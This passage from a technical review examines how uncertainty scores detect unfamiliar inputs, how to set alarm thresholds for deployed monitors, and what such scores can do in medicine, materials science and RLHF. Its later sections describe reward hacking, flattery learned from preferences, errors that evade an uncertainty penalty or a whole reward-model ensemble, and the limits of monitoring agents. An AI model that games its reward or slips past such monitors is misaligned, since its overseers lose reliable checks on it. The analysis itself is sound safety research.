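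Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause of the hole open, but it could be undertraining. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so the smallest training sets produced the fewest weight updates, and barely trained networks may all make similar low-confidence predictions. The hole would then come from the training procedure, not the posterior. Ensembles and dropout are both rough approximations of the posterior, and the study did not test the Laplace approximation.

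### Familiar inputs with high uncertainty

An OOD detector that relies on epistemic uncertainty can also make the opposite error and flag an input from the training distribution. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a classifier is trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat. Pictures of cats come from the training distribution, but the network has learned very little about them, so its epistemic uncertainty should be high and the detector would wrongly flag them as OOD.

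Ambiguous images cause false alarms of another kind. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs. Output uncertainty was much higher for them than for other familiar images. Scores based on the output barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of around 0.6.

A model of the inputs can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned these frequencies would rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat.

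Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty should prevent the false alarms on ambiguous images, but the separation often fails. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. They divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty, so a ratio near zero means a clean separation.

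When they trained a low-rank Gaussian distribution over the weights of every layer, the size of this ratio never exceeded 0.04. When they trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio averaged 0.11 for a full-rank distribution and 0.10 for Monte Carlo dropout. When they put a low-rank Bayesian last layer on a frozen pretrained network, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' test of the Laplace approximation also used a frozen network with a Bayesian last layer, so it may have measured a poor version of epistemic uncertainty.

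### Rankings on image benchmarks

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods under common test conditions in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. The table gives the AUROC for some of them, averaged over three runs, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. DDU measures the density of training examples around the new input in feature space. It represents the distance-based approach here because the benchmark has no nearest-neighbor or Mahalanobis detector. The credal wrapper turns an ensemble's predictions into a set of possible probability distributions and uses the size of that set to measure uncertainty.

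| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

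On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation matched the deep ensemble but did not require training several networks. It clearly outperformed the plain network on far-OOD images, but its gain on near-OOD images was only 0.008, about the size of the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the plain network.

Some of Laplace's gain may come from softer probabilities rather than the shape of the posterior. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number and does not account for uncertainty about the weights, beat Laplace on ImageNet's near-OOD images and achieved more than half of Laplace's gain on far-OOD images. With many classes, this division can change which inputs look most uncertain.

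DDU's results show how much a distance-based score depends on the features. DDU was among the better methods on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet's near-OOD images it scored almost 0.1 below the plain network. Features that separate a thousand classes may place an unfamiliar class close to a familiar one that it resembles.

The same benchmark also measured how well each method chooses which ImageNet predictions to withhold because they are likely to be wrong. Laplace was better than the plain network at finding unfamiliar images but worse at this task, with an area under the accuracy–rejection curve of 0.916 compared with 0.927. DDU reached 0.928.

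### Rankings on a flow simulation

Results from image classifiers don't always hold for networks that output physical quantities. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) studied a network meant to replace a computationally demanding simulation of molecules in a fluid. They trained it on the swirling flow behind a cylinder and tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar data: the same flow far from the training regions, a smooth flow between two plates (Couette flow), and random numbers.

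The table gives the AUROC for the part of the network that compresses and reconstructs the flow. The Gaussian process is a distance-based method whose uncertainty grows as the compressed input gets farther from the training data.

| Method | Same flow, distant region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
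| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.004 means that the Laplace score ranked almost every sample of Couette flow as more familiar than the familiar data. Ebert and colleagues suggest that this resulted from the local approximation around the minimum and the shortcuts they took to compute it. Their version covered at most 30 weights in the last layer and ignored correlations between them, so the result is weak evidence about the full method.

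The simplicity of Couette flow may also have contributed. If the weights are uncorrelated, the variance of an output is Σhᵢ²vᵢ, where hᵢ is a feature and vᵢ is the variance of its weight. If a smooth flow produces small features, it gets a low score no matter how unfamiliar it is. Short gradients may have caused the same problem for SLU on pictures of clothing.

The Gaussian process results are probably too optimistic, because Ebert and colleagues chose the process's settings partly for how clearly they separated the unfamiliar datasets. The Gaussian process also scored Couette flow as less familiar than random numbers, which Ebert and colleagues consider undesirable if the network generalizes well to such a simple flow. A network can handle an input correctly even when the input's distance in feature space is large.

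### Whether OOD detection is a fair test

If epistemic uncertainty and novelty are different, a method can fail at OOD detection and still measure epistemic uncertainty well. Hofman and colleagues compared three tasks and found that mutual information was best for OOD detection, but they warn against reading too much into such results. AUROC depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test, and nobody can check the measure directly because the true uncertainty can't be observed.

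In the original fruit shop, where every training basket has one apple and one pear, a perfect score gives zero to any basket with equal numbers of each. If the OOD test set consists of baskets with fifty of each, the score can't separate them from the training baskets, and its AUROC is 0.5. If the test set instead consists of exchanges of a pear for an apple, the same score on the same model has an AUROC of 1.

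This defense also weakens the favorable results, since a high AUROC might come from a convenient choice of unfamiliar data. Some of these results are still encouraging. Toure and Stephens compared mutual information with the softmax baseline using the same Bayesian networks. When a network trained on images of clothing received Japanese characters, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.724 and the baseline had 0.665. When a network trained on intensive-care records was tested on newborns, the AUROCs were 0.802 and 0.688. They explicitly do not claim that such scores reliably detect OOD inputs in general.

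Active learning is a fairer test of epistemic uncertainty, because new labels should help most where the existing data don't determine the answer. The *probly* benchmark ran this test by measuring average accuracy as the training set grew, and Laplace did not do well overall. Choosing examples by Laplace's epistemic uncertainty gave better accuracy than a plain network with randomly chosen examples on a dataset of capital letters (94.6% vs. 93.4%), but worse accuracy on CIFAR-10 (75.3% vs. 79.4%) and on a synthetic dataset (57.4% vs. 87.5%). The choice of examples may not explain all of the shortfall, because the Laplace networks may also have made worse predictions from the same examples.

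## Using these scores to flag unfamiliar situations in deployed systems

For AUROC and active learning, a score only has to rank inputs. A monitor in a deployed system receives one input at a time and must either raise an alarm or not, so it also needs a threshold. Its operators have to decide what an alarm should trigger.

### What a monitor needs

Computing scores based on curvature or weight noise requires access to the network's weights. A company that uses another company's language model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, though it may be able to see output probabilities.

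The Laplace approximation, local ensembles and SCOD also need the training data, but only once, to compute the variances or eigenvectors that the monitor then uses. A developer could supply these along with the weights. Without them, outsiders usually can't apply these methods to large language models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) points out that the training data for such models is typically unavailable even when the weights are public.

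They tested whether other text could stand in for the training data. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort posts from 20 internet newsgroups, then computed the curvature from posts on one group of topics at a time. Each resulting score understated the uncertainty most for the topics used to compute it. After correcting for overall scale, curvature computed from posts about computing gave uncertainties 0.28 times the full-data values for those posts and 1.88 times the full-data values for posts from the "talk" newsgroups.

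Grünefeld and colleagues therefore leave out curvature and use the equal-noise score, the squared length of the prediction gradient. They argue that in a large network the prior dominates in almost every direction, so the posterior has nearly the same spread in all of them. But the few steep directions where this fails may matter most, because the gradients of familiar inputs tend to lie in them. On the newsgroup posts, the gradient score ranked inputs almost exactly as the score with full curvature did, with a correlation of 0.98, but all the test posts came from newsgroups the network had been trained on.

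The extra computation for each input ranges from almost nothing for FOLD to about ten runs of the whole model for the sampling methods.

### Setting a threshold on familiar data

Conformal calibration sets the threshold using familiar inputs that were not used in training. The monitor scores n of these inputs and compares each new input with them:

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

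Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs and the alarm goes off when p is 0.05 or less. A new input then sets off the alarm only if its score is among the five highest of the 100. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score and any network.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) gives the distribution of the rate for a particular set. With 99 calibration inputs, its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so a monitor designed for 5% could easily have a rate of 7%. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.2 points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the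 rate below the target for, say, 90% of calibration sets. Novello and colleagues apply the same correction to benchmark results to get more cautious estimates of AUROC.

None of this limits how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses. The argument uses only the ranks of familiar inputs, so it would hold even if the scores were random. The monitor would then have a 5% false alarm rate but catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. A score that ranks unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones, as SLU did with pictures of clothing, could catch even fewer.

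The limit on false alarms also fails if the familiar inputs change. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, images of ordinary patients no longer come from the same source as the calibration images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a robot's safety filter this way and states that the guarantee covers only in-distribution data. The same restriction applies to the threshold in Lee and Har's robot tests.

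### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a deployed system may rarely see anything new. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%, meaning that its false positive rate is 40% when it correctly identifies 95% of positives. The number of false alarms and missed novel inputs depends on which class counts as positive. If novel inputs are positive, the detector catches about 95 of them but also flags about 3,960 familiar inputs. If familiar inputs are positive, it misses about 40 novel inputs and flags about 495 familiar ones.

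| Positive class | Novel inputs caught | Novel inputs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 95 | 5 | 3,960 | 2.3% |
| Familiar | 60 | 40 | 495 | 10.8% |

If a person spends a minute on each alarm, the first monitor requires about 68 hours of work per 10,000 inputs and the second about 9. The first might still be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a switch to a slower, safer system, but it would be useless if every alarm stopped a production line.

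The current version of the OpenOOD benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the first convention, and the original *OpenOOD* used the second. Other papers are harder to interpret. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts OOD images as positive but defines FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the familiar data is classified correctly. Taken literally, this definition would always give 5%. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for familiar ones, but then describes it as a measure of false alarms. Anyone choosing a detector from published FPR95 figures should check the code that computed them.

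### Medical images

In *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as tumor or healthy tissue. The usual way to compute the diagonal of the Fisher matrix takes 16 times as long when an image's width and height double, because the computation grows with the square of the number of pixels. The researchers found this method impractical even for images of 64 by 64 pixels. Their approximation keeps only diagonal entries as it works backward through the network, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

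The researchers tested the method on images of skin lesions and on scans of brain tumors and the prostate. The unfamiliar skin images included healthy skin and smartphone photographs of lesions. To create unfamiliar scans, they added faults that real scanners produce, such as ghosting and noise.

Laplace had the highest AUROC on the skin and prostate images, but dropout did better on the brain scans. Among the measures of disagreement, the variance of each pixel's prediction and the average divergence between pairs of sampled networks both worked better than mutual information. Measures meant for aleatoric uncertainty did about as well as those meant for epistemic uncertainty, so the results don't show that the detector was responding specifically to gaps in the training data.

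Zepf and colleagues also compared average uncertainty across whole datasets. The average was higher for most of the unfamiliar datasets, but the method did not score scans with simulated patient movement as familiar, even though the training images had included such movement. A 5% or 10% higher average can be informative about a batch of scans but too small to flag a single patient's scan.

Zepf and colleagues calculated AUROCs, which don't need a threshold, so their study doesn't show how many alarms a clinic would get. They also tested only one type of network, the U-Net, although they expect the conclusions to hold for others.

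### Choosing new data in materials science

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, used the loss landscape to choose training data. Their main task was to predict a material's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. In one test they left every compound containing fluorine out of the training data, and in another they left out every compound containing iron. The network's average error on familiar compounds was about 0.04 eV per atom in both tests. It rose to 1.09 on fluorine compounds but only to 0.06 on iron compounds.

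Their uncertainty score took four steps:

1. They moved the trained weights across a plane defined by two eigenvectors of the Hessian, one with a very high eigenvalue and one with a very low one.
2. They kept every point where the training loss stayed below 0.1 eV per atom, about 30 times the original network's loss.
3. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each weight over these points and used them to define a Gaussian.
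4. They drew 500 networks from the Gaussian and measured how much their predictions varied.

The score was generally higher for the fluorine compounds than for familiar ones, so it could help flag them. It was much less useful for choosing which fluorine compounds to train on. Dale and colleagues added the compounds with the highest uncertainty to the training data and compared this with adding compounds at random. The loss-landscape score did no better than random choice until about half of the available fluorine compounds had been added. Disagreement among five separately trained networks did somewhat better, beating random choice after about 20% had been added. For iron, no method was clearly better than random choice.

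Dale and colleagues also tried calibrating the uncertainty estimates on familiar compounds. One method multiplied all the estimates by a constant, which can't change which compounds rank highest. A more flexible method, using a neural network, made the estimates match the errors on familiar compounds but often not on new ones. Random forests and boosted decision trees had similar trouble choosing data. The researchers conclude that disagreement among models may not capture the information the models are missing, and suggest looking at the input features instead.

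The score's design may also explain the poor result. The plane covers only two directions, and an eigenvector with a very low eigenvalue may point along negative curvature instead of a flat valley. The Gaussian then treats the weights as independent, which spreads the noise into directions the data do determine. The study is therefore a weak test of whether flat directions identify useful data, though it is a realistic example of what can happen when someone uses a convenient approximation.

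### Learned models of human values

AI safety researchers are interested in these scores partly because AI systems may learn what people value from a limited set of examples, and the scores might help show where what they have learned stops being valid. The closest existing case is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much they would like a new answer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

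This pushes the reward model away from its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the language model may start to produce answers that were rare or absent among the answers people compared. A search for high scores also favors answers with mistakenly high scores. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a true value of 0. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 900 familiar answers and 2 for 100 unfamiliar ones. The highest score will probably be about 5, for an unfamiliar answer, while the best familiar answer will score about 0.3. Subtracting three standard deviations of the error from each answer's score lowers these two scores to about −1 and 0, so the search picks a familiar answer instead.

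Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of penalty with Laplace-LoRA in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a small reward model with 70 million weights on the choices of a larger one with 7 billion, which stood in for human judgment. In one example of the problem, the small model scored repetitive nonsense about "quality" and "compliance" at 7.1, while the larger model scored it at −0.9.

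The researchers generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They then varied the number of candidate answers and selected the one the small model scored highest. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the larger model's rating of the selected answers eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Adding the penalty improved the ratings considerably. Averaging several reward models also helped, and combining the two methods helped further.

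Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. If r is the uncertain reward and β is the strength of the term that keeps the language model close to its original behavior, the cautious reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). A smaller β lets the language model move further from its original behavior and increases the penalty, σ²/(2β). The formula still depends on having the right variance.

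### Behavior that training left open

A second hope is that these scores can flag inputs for which training didn't determine a system's behavior. Suppose an assistant trains only on tasks where following the user's instructions and pleasing the person who grades the answers lead to the same result. The data then don't determine which it will do when the two conflict, just as the shop's baskets don't determine the difference between the two prices. An input's reach into flat directions might reveal such a conflict before the assistant acts.

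The closest test so far had discouraging results. Madras and colleagues tested networks on faces that broke a pattern in the training photographs. The version of local ensembles that leaves out confidence flagged these faces little better than guessing would, and on one task it did worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the two rules that fit the training photographs lie at separate minima, so a search around one set of weights would miss the other.

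Even a perfect score would not detect a wrong goal that the data support. If the shop's cashier records every price 10% too high, more baskets only narrow the error bars around the wrong prices. Similarly, if people consistently prefer flattering answers, a reward model can learn to reward flattery with little uncertainty. The posterior captures uncertainty about which weights fit those choices, but not about whether the choices reflect what people value. This problem could not arise in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because the larger model supplied the labels and was also the standard for judging the results.

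A search for high scores can also find answers whose reward is wrong but whose reported uncertainty is low. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a reward that is 5 too high and a reported standard deviation of 0.1. After the penalty of three standard deviations, its score is still 4.7 too high and beats everything else. A random set of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one like it, and a set of 12,500 almost always does. Training a language model against the penalized reward could find such answers more efficiently than random sampling. Using several reward models doesn't necessarily solve this, since Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the search fooled all the members of an ensemble at once.

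### Tests on language models and agents

Most tests of curvature on language models cover only a small part of the network. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Laplace-LoRA to models that generate text by filling in gaps over several passes. Laplace-LoRA covers only the adapter. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to models that turn text into vectors. Including more than the last layer took much more computation and brought negligible gains, and a more detailed approximation of the curvature didn't measurably improve the uncertainty estimates.

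Grünefeld and colleagues' gradient score covers a whole language model and takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. Combined with a measure of output uncertainty, it had an average AUROC of 0.63 for detecting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it did little better than chance. Weight noise and embedding noise also did poorly at detecting false facts in biographies.

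Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools, are harder to monitor. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time, but if all the errors occur in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. A monitor can therefore be accurate about every step and still be wrong about the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, makes this point and notes that most work still covers single questions and answers. It adds that some uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, and cannot be measured by examining the model.

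Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. They argue that a useful monitor should estimate whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which is different from estimating how likely the agent is to fail.

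*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that updates the estimated chance of success as an agent works, using the uncertainty of the agent's outputs and feedback from its tools, such as whether a program passed its tests. One version uses only the tool feedback, so it doesn't need the model's token probabilities or weights. Neither this method nor Lin and colleagues' experiments used the curvature of the loss.
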